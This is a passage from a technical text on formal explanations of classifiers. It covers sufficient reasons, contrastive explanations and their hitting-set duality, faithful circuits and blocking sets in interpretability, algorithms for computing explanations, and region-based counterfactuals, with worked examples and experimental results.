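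A strict sufficient reason must keep the class the same under every completion, however unlikely, so it can be too large to be useful. A common remedy is the δ-sufficient reason, which only has to keep the class the same with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. Likewise, Y is contrastive with probability p if redrawing the features in Y, while keeping the rest, changes the class with probability p.

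Setting δ to 1 recovers the strict definition of a sufficient reason but not of a contrastive explanation, although Bassan and colleagues say it recovers both. Redrawing discrete features may reproduce the original instance, which leaves the class unchanged, so the probability of a change can't normally reach 1. The strict definition of a contrastive explanation requires only that this probability be above zero.

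The complement relation still holds when the thresholds are matched properly, because the class stays the same with probability at least δ exactly when it changes with probability at most 1 − δ. Monotonicity fails, and the small network is a counterexample. The first row of numbers below gives the chance that the instance (1,0,1), which is in class 1, keeps its class when the features in S are fixed and each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second row gives the average of this chance over all eight possible instances.

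| Features fixed | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (1,0,1) | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all instances | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.813 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |

With δ = 0.7, {1} is a sufficient reason at (1,0,1) but the larger set {1,2} is not. Fixing x₂ at 0 rules out the inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are both 1, all of which are in class 1. So fixing a feature at its actual value can make the classification less likely.

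The duality fails along with monotonicity. The minimal 0.7-sufficient reasons at (1,0,1) are {1} and {3}. The only minimal set that changes the class with probability above 0.3 is {3}, which changes it with probability 0.5. The duality would require {3} to share a feature with every minimal sufficient reason, but it shares none with {1}.

The averages in the second row never fall when a feature is added. Bassan and colleagues prove this for every classifier and every distribution of inputs, for both sufficient and contrastive reasons. We can see why by grouping inputs that agree on S, so that redrawing the other features keeps an input within its group. If a fraction p of a group is in class 1, the classes of the original and redrawn inputs match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more feature splits each group, and p is the average of the fractions in the new groups. Since p² + (1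 − p)² is a convex function of p, its average over the new groups is at least its value for the old group. In the small network, fixing feature 2 splits one group with p = 5/8 into two with p = 1/2 and p = 3/4. The probability of a match falls from 0.531 to 0.5 in the first and rises to 0.625 in the second, so the average rises.

With everything outside Y fixed, the average chance that redrawing Y changes the class is 1 minus the average chance that the class stays the same. The complement relation and monotonicity therefore hold for the averages, and so does the hitting-set theorem. At δ = 0.85, the minimal sufficient reasons in the second row are {1,3} and {2,3}. The minimal sets that change the class with average probability above 0.15 are {3} and {1,2}. Each collection consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other.

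Monotonicity also makes the averaged explanations much easier to compute, because dropping features one at a time then always ends at a minimal set. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, Bassan and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal averaged reason of either kind for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. For a single instance, no such algorithm exists for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP. Even for a single decision tree with independent features, finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason is hard for one instance, although the averaged version is easy.

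The gap is wider still for minimum sets. If the features are independent, a greedy method finds an averaged contrastive reason whose size is at most the minimum times a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rows in the dataset. For a single instance, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor, even with one row, unless P = NP. A drawback of the averaged version is that some classifiers with n features have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient reasons, whereas the strict global definition gives only one.

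An average also gives little information about a particular input. Fixing features 1 and 3 preserves the small network's class with probability 0.875 on average. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the probability is only 0.5, because the class then depends entirely on x₂.

### Circuits and blocking sets

The proof of the duality uses features only as elements of a set, so other elements can take their place. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, often by looking for circuits, which are small groups of neurons or other components that reproduce a given behaviour without the rest of the network. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the activations of all the other components, for example with zeros, average values or values from another input, which is called patching. If the output stays close enough to the original, the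 circuit is faithful.

A faithful circuit resembles a sufficient reason, with components in place of features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a counterpart of the contrastive explanation called a blocking set, which is a set of components that includes at least one from every faithful circuit. The paper proves that a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and that a smallest hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

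They assume that faithfulness is monotone, so that adding components to a faithful circuit never spoils it. An example of theirs shows how this can fail. A network has two binary inputs and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network's output is 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Equal components cancel out, so the network computes x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also computes x₂ on all four inputs when the missing components are set to 0.

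The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not, because nothing cancels v₂. Adding v₃ makes the circuit faithful again. Removing any one component from {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes it unfaithful, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. Testing minimality by dropping one component at a time therefore wrongly classifies {v₁, v₂, v₃} as minimal.

The theorem still holds in this example. If a circuit C hits every blocking set, the components outside C are not a blocking set, so some faithful circuit avoids them all and lies inside C. If C is as small as possible, it must be that circuit. This argument doesn't use monotonicity, but the single-circuit test for blocking sets does. By definition, a set is blocking if every circuit that leaves it out is unfaithful, so one would have to try all of those circuits. With a monotone criterion, it is enough to try the largest, which is the whole network without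 the set, because if that circuit is unfaithful, all the smaller ones are too.

On the six-component network, this quick test wrongly suggests that a faithful circuit needs at least five components, when {v₁} alone is faithful. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes its output, so the test returns five blocking sets of one component each, and their only minimal hitting set contains all five components. The true minimal blocking sets are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}, and {v₁} hits both.

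Hadad and colleagues therefore look for criteria that are monotone by construction. Their criterion requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the network's for every input in a region Z, and for every patching of the components outside the circuit with activations that arise from inputs in a region Z′ containing Z. When a component joins the circuit, it computes its own value instead of taking a patched one. If that value was already among the allowed patches, the criterion already covered this case, so the larger circuit is still faithful.

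To make sure that the value was already allowed, they require that activations from different inputs can be combined. If one input produces certain activations in some components and another input produces certain activations in others, some input in Z′ must produce both. Taken literally, this condition is very strong, because the activations of one layer in an ordinary layered network determine those of the next. No input can combine one image's first layer with another image's second layer unless the two second layers happen to be equal. A stricter criterion would avoid this difficulty, though fewer circuits would pass it. It would let each missing component take any value in a range wide enough to include whatever it could compute from the inputs and the other components' ranges.

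### Circuits in vision models

To check a circuit over a whole region of inputs, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. They start from the full network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal if the proof succeeds. The comparison method removes components in the same order but tests each circuit only on a batch of three unaltered images. In both methods, removed components output zero.

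The table gives averages over at least 100 batches for each network. A circuit counts as robust if the verifier can prove that the tolerance holds for all small changes to the images. The percentages leave out the few cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

| Network | Components | Size, tested on images | Robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
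| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits are all robust, since the method accepts only robust circuits, and they are only slightly larger than those from the comparison method. The comparison method took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed on inputs close to the images it had tested them on. It is a weak baseline because it never tests altered images. Searching for adversarial examples at each step would presumably have caught many of the failures with much less computation than a proof.

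The small difference in size also depends on the radius. In the table, each pixel of a digit can change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the circuits from the comparison method was robust, and the verified ones grew to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

Another experiment varied the patched values instead of the images. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance for all allowed patches in 33 to 63% of cases, depending on the network and method. The CIFAR-10 percentages exclude almost a third of the cases, because the verifier didn't finish on them. The verified circuits were about the same size, and for the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages.

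Hadad and colleagues used the duality itself in a test on 50 single digits, where circuits had to tolerate changes to the image and to the patched values at once. They checked whether sets of up to three neurons were blocking sets, which took thousands of calls to the verifier per image, and computed a smallest hitting set of those they found. If the criterion is monotone, the size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, as with an incomplete list of contrastive explanations. If the hitting set is also faithful, it is a smallest circuit.

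For some images, removing neurons one at a time produced a circuit exactly as small as the bound. For some, the verifier proved that the hitting set was faithful. No circuit was smaller than its bound, as expected under monotonicity, but the test did not meet the condition that guarantees monotonicity because the patched values all came from one input at a time. Hadad and colleagues excluded one case from the results because the criterion was so loose that the empty circuit passed.

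## Computing each kind of explanation from the other

Programs that compute formal explanations mostly work by using a verifier to check whether different sets of features are sufficient. When a set is not sufficient, the verifier's counterexample shows that changing features outside the set can change the prediction, so every call gives information about both sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Each call can be slow, so the number of calls matters.

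### Deleting features one at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal sufficient reason is to start with all the features, which are always sufficient, and try to drop each one in turn. The program drops a feature for good if the remaining set is still sufficient, and keeps it otherwise. With n features, this takes n calls to the sufficiency check. One pass is enough because, if a set is insufficient without a feature, then by monotonicity the smaller sets that come later are insufficient without it too.

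At (1,1,1) in the small network, if the program tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, it drops feature 1 because {2,3} is sufficient, then drops feature 2 because {3} is sufficient, and returns {3}. In the order 3, 2, 1, it drops feature 3 but has to keep the other two, so it returns {1,2}. Both results are minimal, but someone who saw only the second run could not tell from it that a one-feature reason exists.

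For a contrastive explanation, the program again starts with all the features, but it drops a feature when the verifier does find a witness that leaves that feature unchanged. In the order 1, 2, 3, the program drops feature 1 because the witness (1,0,0) leaves it unchanged. It keeps features 2 and 3 because neither (1,1,0) nor (1,0,1) is in class 0, so the result is {2,3}. A witness can save calls to the verifier when it differs from the instance on only a few features. If it differs on three of 60, the program can drop the other 57 at once.

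The same procedure works for any monotone property. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) treats a range of problems in logic this way, including minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction subsets.

### Why sufficient reasons take more calls

Deletion finds either a contrastive explanation or a sufficient reason with a number of calls that is linear in the number of features. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues state that one contrastive explanation takes only a logarithmic number of calls, whereas every known method for a sufficient reason needs a linear number in the worst case. The logarithmic figure depends on a more powerful query, which checks whether any input that differs from the instance on at most k features has another class.

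With 60 features, the program can find the smallest k with a yes-answer in at most six queries by binary search, starting with k = 30 and then trying 15 or 45 depending on the answer. The witness for that k gives a contrastive explanation of minimum size, which is also minimal. This query is still in NP, but the matching question for sufficient reasons is in Σ₂ᵖ, so a single call to an ordinary verifier can't be expected to answer it.

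Ordinary queries also can't do much better than deletion when the sufficient reason is large, because proving that a reason with m features is minimal requires a separate counterexample for each feature. No input can serve for two features, since each counterexample must match the instance on every other feature in the reason. A verifier that returns one input per call therefore needs m calls.

The logarithmic bound is a poor guide to running time, since a query about every set of up to 30 features may be far harder than a query about one set. Marques-Silva adds that the bound assumes all features are equally hard to change, and that algorithms that are faster in practice may make more calls.

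The running time depends on the answers to the calls as well as their number. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) describes calls that find an input as fast and calls that prove none exists as slow. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the datasets averaged 27 features, and for tree ensembles a sufficient reason averaged about nine features and a contrastive explanation about two. With those figures, deletion needs 18 of the slow calls, which prove sufficiency, to find the sufficient reason, but only two to find the contrastive explanation. The measured gap was smaller, with an average of 1.5 seconds for a sufficient reason and 0.8 seconds for a contrastive explanation.

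### The hitting-set loop

Deletion finds a minimal sufficient reason but not necessarily a minimum one. To find a minimum one, a program can use contrastive explanations as a guide. It keeps a list of those it has found, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a smallest set of features that hits every contrastive explanation on the list.
2. Ask the verifier whether the proposed set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
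3. Otherwise, take the features on which the counterexample differs from the instance, shrink them to a minimal contrastive explanation by deletion, and add it to the list.

At (1,1,1), the loop can run like this:

| Pass | Known contrastive explanations | Proposed set | Verifier's answer | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ∅ | not sufficient: (0,0,0) is in class 0 | {1,3} |
| 2 | {1,3} | {1} | not sufficient: (1,0,0) is in class 0 | {2,3} |
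| 3 | {1,3}, {2,3} | {3} | sufficient | – |

In the first pass, the counterexample differs from the instance on all three features. Feature 2 can be dropped because (0,1,0) is also in class 0, which leaves {1,3}. In the second pass, {1} and {3} both hit {1,3}, the only explanation on the list. If the program had proposed {3}, it would have finished one pass earlier.

The loop always terminates. A counterexample to the proposed set changes none of the set's features, so the contrastive explanation it yields doesn't overlap with the set. Every contrastive explanation already on the list does overlap with the set, so this one must be new, and there are only finitely many to find.

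The answer is a minimum sufficient reason even if the list is incomplete when the loop stops, because every sufficient reason has to hit everything on the list and no set smaller than the proposed one does. So the loop has to prove a proposed set sufficient only once, in the last pass. Each earlier proposal fails and produces a witness.

The procedure can be slow for two reasons. The number of passes can be exponential in the number of features, and the first step, finding a smallest hitting set, is NP-hard. However, that step doesn't involve the classifier, and modern optimisation solvers often handle it well.

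The loop also needs a definite answer from the verifier on each proposed set. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns neither a proof that would let the loop stop nor a witness that would show what to add. A timeout does less harm to deletion, which can keep the feature being tested and still end with a sufficient set. The two methods can be combined, with deletion giving an upper limit on the size of the smallest reason and the unfinished loop giving a lower limit.

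### Listing every explanation

A small change makes the loop list all the minimal explanations of both kinds. When a proposed set is sufficient, the program records it and then proposes only sets that don't contain it. In the example, after recording {3}, the program needs a set that hits {1,3} and {2,3} without using feature 3. The only one is {1,2}, which is also sufficient. The program then has no sets left to propose, so both lists are complete.

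The program can list contrastive explanations without hitting sets. After finding {1,3}, it searches for a class-0 input that keeps feature 1 or feature 3 unchanged, and finds (1,0,0). It then searches for one that also keeps feature 2 or feature 3 unchanged, and finds none. Each explanation found adds a simple condition on the next witness. A sufficient reason gives no such condition, because it is a statement about all completions, not one input. *Towards Efficient Axiom Pinpointing of EL+ Ontologies* (2015), which deals with the same problem for logical statements, explains that early methods therefore listed all the contrastive sets before producing any of the other kind. This order can still be faster when the contrastive list is short.

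In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues used the hitting-set loop to compute the full lists for six datasets from the previous section. Their boosted ensembles had 50 trees of depth 3 per class. The table gives averages per instance.

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (bad loans) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
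| Spambase (spam email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| German (credit risk) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |

This works out to about four calls per explanation on five of the datasets and six on the German data. The hardest instances needed up to 7,829 calls and 193 seconds. These were small problems, and for Spambase the researchers had to cut the input to ten words per email. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva got similarly encouraging results for ordered lists of if-then rules in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), where listing every explanation was feasible in most cases.

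Later results on larger inputs are less encouraging. Yu and colleagues explained 75 predictions made by boosted trees on texts and on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They ran the loop in both directions, since a program can also propose sets that hit all the known sufficient reasons and test whether those sets are contrastive. Proposing sufficient reasons took an average of 3,255 seconds per instance, and proposing contrastive explanations took 19,312 seconds. The slowest run took over 15 hours.

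The slower direction had the advantage of quickly collecting a varied sample of sufficient reasons, because most of its early proposals fail and each failure yields one. Yu and colleagues wanted such a sample so they could estimate how often each feature occurs in sufficient reasons. Their final method, which starts in the slower direction and switches partway, took 3,510 seconds on average.

Listing only the smallest contrastive explanations, along with all their witnesses, can also take too long. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this for tree ensembles in 2026, counting inputs that the trees don't distinguish as one witness. The program reached its five-minute limit in 428 of 3,755 cases. In the cases that finished, the median number of witnesses was 19 and the maximum was 17,697.

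Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, applied the loop to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels. They erase a concept from the network's internal representation of an image and see whether the prediction changes. They also assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They can therefore test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by running the network once with all the others erased, without a verifier. The result is guaranteed only for erasures, and only if the assumption holds.

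Even with such quick checks, they found that listing every explanation was often infeasible with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, so they capped the loop at 250 passes. For one network's correctly classified pictures of cars, using one method of erasure, the capped loop found an average of 42.5 sufficient reasons and 8.0 contrastive explanations per image. When they tried the explanations found for each picture on all the others, the averages rose to 548 sufficient reasons and 1,602 contrastive explanations, so the loop had clearly missed most of them.

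### Networks that act over many steps

A robot's controller runs its network repeatedly, and each action affects the network's next input. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines a sufficient reason for a whole run as a set of features for each step, such that fixing them all guarantees every action in the run.

Suppose the small network controls a machine in which feature 3 never changes between steps, while the other two features may change freely. The machine goes through the states (1,1,1) and (1,0,1), and the network outputs class 1 both times. Fixing feature 3 at the first step is enough to explain both outputs, because it also fixes feature 3 at the second step. Explaining each step separately would needlessly list feature 3 twice.

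Bassan and colleagues look for contrastive explanations at a single step, which are usually small and easy to find, and then work backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow the change. This avoids having to join a copy of the network for each step into one large network and explain that, which could be slow because verification time can grow exponentially with network size. In the example, changing feature 3 at the second step gives (1,0,0) and class 0. That state can occur only if feature 3 also changes at the first step, so the contrastive explanation for the run is feature 3 at both steps. If no earlier change could lead to the altered state, the program would discard that state.

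After finding all the contrastive explanations, the method computes one smallest hitting set. It follows the older approach of listing every contrastive explanation first, instead of using the propose-and-check loop. In tests on 931 runs of an agent that moves around a grid, with eight inputs per step and up to 14 steps, it found a minimum sufficient reason in 99.7% of cases, taking 39 seconds on average. The comparison method, which applied an earlier algorithm for minimum reasons to the joined-up network, finished in only 29.8% of cases, and those took 405 seconds on average. In one eight-step run, fixing five of the 64 inputs was enough to guarantee the agent's whole path.

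### What a partial list can prove

A few witnesses can prove that no small sufficient reason exists. If no two of k contrastive explanations share a feature, a sufficient reason must contain a different feature from each, so it has at least k features. At (1,0,0) in the small network, {2} is contrastive with witness (1,1,0), and {3} with witness (1,0,1). Two runs of the network confirm both, which proves that every sufficient reason for this instance has at least two features.

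Contrastive explanations can make it much easier to prove that a sufficient reason is minimum. In the earlier example of a five-feature reason among 60 features, five contrastive explanations that share no features are enough to rule out all 487,635 four-feature sets. A full proof must also show that the five-feature set is sufficient.

Counting contrastive explanations that don't overlap gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient reason, but this bound can be too low. Suppose a classifier outputs the majority vote of three binary features. At (1,1,1), any two features form a minimal contrastive explanation, and any two of these explanations overlap. The count therefore shows only that a sufficient reason has at least one feature, although it needs two. The smallest hitting set of all three pairs has two features, so it gives the right bound. But with a long list of explanations, confirming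 that no smaller set hits all of them may itself be a hard problem.

A partial list still can't prove that any set is sufficient. At (1,0,0), the set {2,3} hits both contrastive explanations found so far and is sufficient, but proving this also requires checking (0,0,0), the only other completion of {2,3}. If that input were in class 1, the two witnesses would be the same, but {1} would be contrastive too, and the only sufficient reason would be {1,2,3}.

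The list still needs a proof that it is complete, which is as hard to check as sufficiency. In the direct listing method, the verifier provides this proof when it finds no further witness.

The list may also be exponentially long, as the pairs of features in the previous section showed. The list of sufficient reasons may be too. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses the same loop to explain why simple string-recognising machines accept or reject an input, and notes that the number of sufficient reasons can be exponential in the size of the machine.

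Some questions about sufficient reasons remain hard even for someone who has the complete list of contrastive explanations. Yu and colleagues proved that computing the share of minimal sufficient reasons in which a feature appears is #P-hard, even if every contrastive explanation has just two features. In the museum example, the features are junctions and the contrastive explanations are corridors, so the minimal sufficient reasons are the ways of guarding every corridor without a superfluous guard. Counting these is #P-complete. But it is easy to tell whether a feature appears in any sufficient reason, because it does exactly when it appears in a contrastive explanation on the list.

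Methods for one kind of explanation don't always carry over to the other either. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive models whose components may each depend on several features. One of its methods for minimum sufficient reasons also works for minimum contrastive explanations once the fixed and free features are swapped, but another doesn't. That method tests sufficiency by setting the free features separately for each component, even when two components share a feature. As with linear relaxation, a proof of sufficiency under these looser rules is valid for real inputs. But if the class changes, a shared feature may have been set to 0 in one component and 1 in another, which is impossible in a real input. In that case, the method has neither proved sufficiency nor found a witness.

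If a program added a set that isn't really contrastive to its list of contrastive explanations, it would also lose the lower bound, because a sufficient reason doesn't have to hit that set. Running the classifier on each witness prevents this.

### Decision trees

For a single decision tree, a program can list all the minimal contrastive explanations in polynomial time, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). For each leaf whose class differs from the instance's, the program notes the features whose values in the instance conflict with the path to that leaf. Changing exactly those features sends the input to that leaf, so they form a contrastive set. Discarding every set that contains another leaves the full list of minimal ones.

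A decision tree for the small network's function might test x₃ first, then x₁ if x₃ = 0, and then x₂ if x₁ = 1. It has two class-0 leaves. The path to one requires x₃ = 0 and x₁ = 0, which conflicts with (1,1,1) on features 1 and 3. The path to the other requires x₃ = 0, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which conflicts with (1,1,1) on features 2 and 3. The sets {1,3} and {2,3} are the two contrastive explanations that the loop found.

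The list is complete because every witness ends at one of these leaves, and so must change all the features that conflict with that leaf's path. The minimal contrastive explanations can't outnumber the leaves, but there can be exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, even in shallow trees. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets and counted both kinds of explanation, using a model-counting program for the sufficient reasons because there were often too many to list. The table gives the median counts per instance for five of the datasets.

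| Dataset | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Compas | 13 | 16 |
| Spambase | 50 | 15,712 |
| Recidivism | 54 | 10,387 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 62 | about 14.8 million |
| Lending | 157 | about 459 trillion |

The recidivism and lending figures are far higher than in the 2020 experiments on boosted trees, where the averages were 16.4 and 1.8 sufficient reasons. Much of the difference is probably because Audemard and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees, which averaged almost 14,000 nodes for the recidivism data, and counted each yes/no test in a tree as a separate feature. Splitting one numerical feature into many tests creates many more combinations, so the number of explanations depends on how the input is described as well as on the classifier.

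## Counterfactuals that hold for a whole region

A witness shows that one altered input gets a different class, but inputs close to the witness may still get the original class. In the real-valued version of the small network, where each feature can be anything from 0 to 1, (0.2, 1, 0.25) is a witness for {1,3} at (1,1,1), because y = 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.05. If either changed feature is 0.1 higher, y rises to 0.05 and the class is 1 again.

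Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* that tools that look for the smallest change tend to stop just past the decision boundary, so someone who follows their advice almost exactly can still be refused. In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how often small errors undo a counterfactual. They ran the Wachter method on ten inputs from each of four datasets and added a little random noise to 50 copies of each result (a standard deviation of 0.01, on features scaled to run from 0 to 1). Between 51% and 97% of the copies kept the new class, depending on the dataset. For Growing Spheres, the range was 67% to 93%. Ten inputs per dataset is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the problem isn't rare.

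### A margin around the witness

One remedy is to require the model to assign the new class to every input within some distance ρ of the witness. Maragno and colleagues look for the witness that meets this requirement and is closest to the instance. If ρ limits the change to each feature separately, the region is a box, and the advice can be a range, such as a salary between $50,000 and $54,200. In the small network, (0,1,0) has a margin of 0.2. Even if x₁ and x₃ are both as high as 0.2, y is at most −0.1.

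Their algorithm resembles the hitting-set loop. It proposes the closest input that keeps the new class under every disturbance found so far, then searches for a new disturbance that brings back the old class, and stops when it finds none. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar loop, but shapes the set of disturbances to match the data distribution.

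A margin of this kind allows small changes to the features, but it doesn't show which features could change a lot and which ones the new class depends on.

### Features to change and features to hold

The conjunctive counterfactual, which Ignatiev and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper, separates these features. It has three parts: a set Y of features to change, a witness w that supplies their new values, and a set H of features to hold at their original values. All other features are free. The set Y qualifies if

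Let v be an input to a model f, and let Y be the set of features to change. A counterfactual holds for a whole region if there are new values w for the features in Y, and a set H of features kept at their values in v, such that every input x matching both gets a different output from v. The features outside Y and H can take any values. Formally, the condition is ∃H ∃w ∀x: if xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in H, then f(x) ≠ f(v).

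Here H contains no feature from Y, and w agrees with the instance v outside Y. A targeted version requires a specific new class rather than any class other than the original.

The input (1,0,0) is in class 0, and one such counterfactual for it changes x₂ to 1 and holds x₁ at 1. The witness is (1,1,0), and x₃ can take either value because (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) are both in class 1. Another changes x₃ to 1 and holds nothing fixed, since all four inputs with x₃ = 1 are in class 1.

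No minimal explanation of (1,0,0) of either kind includes feature 1, but the first of these counterfactuals lists it among the features to hold.

Y qualifies exactly when it is contrastive, because H can always consist of every feature outside Y, which shrinks the region to the witness alone. Deciding whether Y qualifies is therefore no harder than deciding whether it is contrastive, even though a formula that begins with "there exists" and continues with "for all" usually indicates a problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The interesting question is how few features H can contain.

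### Extending a contrastive explanation

Since w and v agree on H, the guarantee means that Y and H together are a sufficient reason for the class of w. A program can therefore find a small H by looking for a minimal sufficient reason for the witness. That reason must contain all of Y, which it always does if Y is minimal.

To see why, let Y be a minimal contrastive explanation with witness w. If we return one feature i of Y to its original value in w, the result differs from v only on the rest of Y, so it must have the original class, because otherwise Y would not be minimal. Changing feature i alone in w therefore changes the class, and by the duality, every sufficient reason for w must include i. The same is true of every other feature in Y, so every sufficient reason for w contains all of Y. Ignatiev and colleagues state only that some minimal sufficient reason for w does.

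At (1,1,1), for example, {1,3} is a minimal contrastive explanation with witness (0,1,0). Resetting feature 1 gives (1,1,0) and resetting feature 3 gives (0,1,1), both in class 1. Every sufficient reason for (0,1,0) therefore contains features 1 and 3. Setting x₁ and x₃ to 0 produces class 0 whatever x₂ is, so these two features are sufficient and H is empty.

The algorithm finds Y and w by deletion, then runs deletion again on the features outside Y to find a sufficient reason for w. If two of 60 features change, the second stage tests the other 58.

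The result fails if the witness includes an unnecessary change. Changing both x₂ and x₃ at (1,0,0) gives (1,1,1), for which {3} is a sufficient reason that leaves out feature 2. Ignatiev and colleagues computed sufficient reasons for the points that other tools returned, and counted how often the reason omitted a changed feature. For tree ensembles, this happened with 22.6% of DiCE's points, 0.7% of Growing Spheres' and 99.2% of Wachter's. For ReLU networks, the figures were 9.2%, 6.1% and 82.6%. The omission is easy to repair by returning the omitted features to their original values, because the sufficient reason still guarantees the new class.

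### Checking the three parts

Given Y, w and H, a checker can confirm that Y is contrastive by running the classifier once on w. The guarantee for the region is a claim of sufficiency, so checking it generally requires a verifier. If the verifier runs out of time or finds an exception in the region, the witness w still proves that Y is contrastive.

The experiments relied on solvers for the regional guarantees. For the neural networks, the researchers reran every witness on the original model, but when the solver found no exception, it produced no proof that they could check. The solver could also have missed exceptions narrower than its 10⁻⁴ margin.

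### Times and sizes

All three kinds of explanation were computed within the five-minute limit for all 3,755 predictions on both types of model. The table gives mean sizes and times, with median times in brackets.

| Explanation | Features, tree ensembles | Time, tree ensembles | Features, ReLU networks | Time, ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 2.0 | 0.78 s (0.18 s) | 2.1 | 0.06 s (0.03 s) |
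| Sufficient reason | 9.0 | 1.53 s (0.27 s) | 19.7 | 0.24 s (0.08 s) |
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 2.0 changed, 8.2 held | 2.10 s (0.50 s) | 2.1 changed, 20.6 held | 0.31 s (0.08 s) |

The combined form takes about as long as its two stages together. The neural networks had only 24 hidden neurons each, and a different solver handled them, so their short times don't mean that networks are easier than trees.

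The conjunctive counterfactuals changed no more features than DiCE's points in 87% of cases for trees and 80% for networks. DiCE sometimes changed fewer features because deletion doesn't always find a minimum set.

How much the guarantee adds depends on how many features are free. For tree ensembles, an average of 58% of features were free, but some of these are free only because the trees never use them. On the "promoters" dataset, the ensemble uses one of 58 features, so the other 57 are automatically free. Among the features that the trees do use, the average is 49%.

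For neural networks, only 17% of features were free on average, and 21.8% of the counterfactuals had no free features, so their "region" was just the witness. This was partly because many witnesses lay close to the boundary, where a change to almost any other feature can restore the old class. Moving the witness away from the boundary beforehand raised the average share of free features to 22% and cut the share of counterfactuals with none to 11.8%. This helped little on the "shuttle" dataset, where 66% of the counterfactuals still covered only the witness, compared with 71% before.

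### What the region leaves out

The free features can take any value, but the changed ones must take exactly the witness's values. In the real-valued small network, the witness (0.2, 1, 0.25) gives a valid conjunctive counterfactual that changes features 1 and 3 and leaves feature 2 free, with no features held. It is valid because y stays at or below −0.05 for every allowed x₂, but raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 can restore class 1.

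This problem affects tree ensembles less because their thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and all values in an interval have the same effect. The guarantee therefore extends to the whole interval. For a neural network, a verifier could also let the changed features vary within a small margin, but more features might then have to be held fixed.

Neither a margin nor a conjunctive counterfactual protects against a change to the classifier. Suppose a model assigns class 1 when x₂ ≥ 1, so every input within 0.1 of (20, 1.1) is in class 1. If retraining tilts the boundary slightly, so that class 1 requires x₂ ≥ 1 + 0.01x₁, then x₂ must be at least 1.2 when x₁ = 20, and the counterfactual (20, 1.1) fails. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work that bounds the probability that a counterfactual for a random forest remains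 valid after retraining.

### Closest-world counterfactuals

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave a different account, on which "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this account to classifiers with binary features. The worlds are inputs, and the closest ones differ from the original input in the fewest features.

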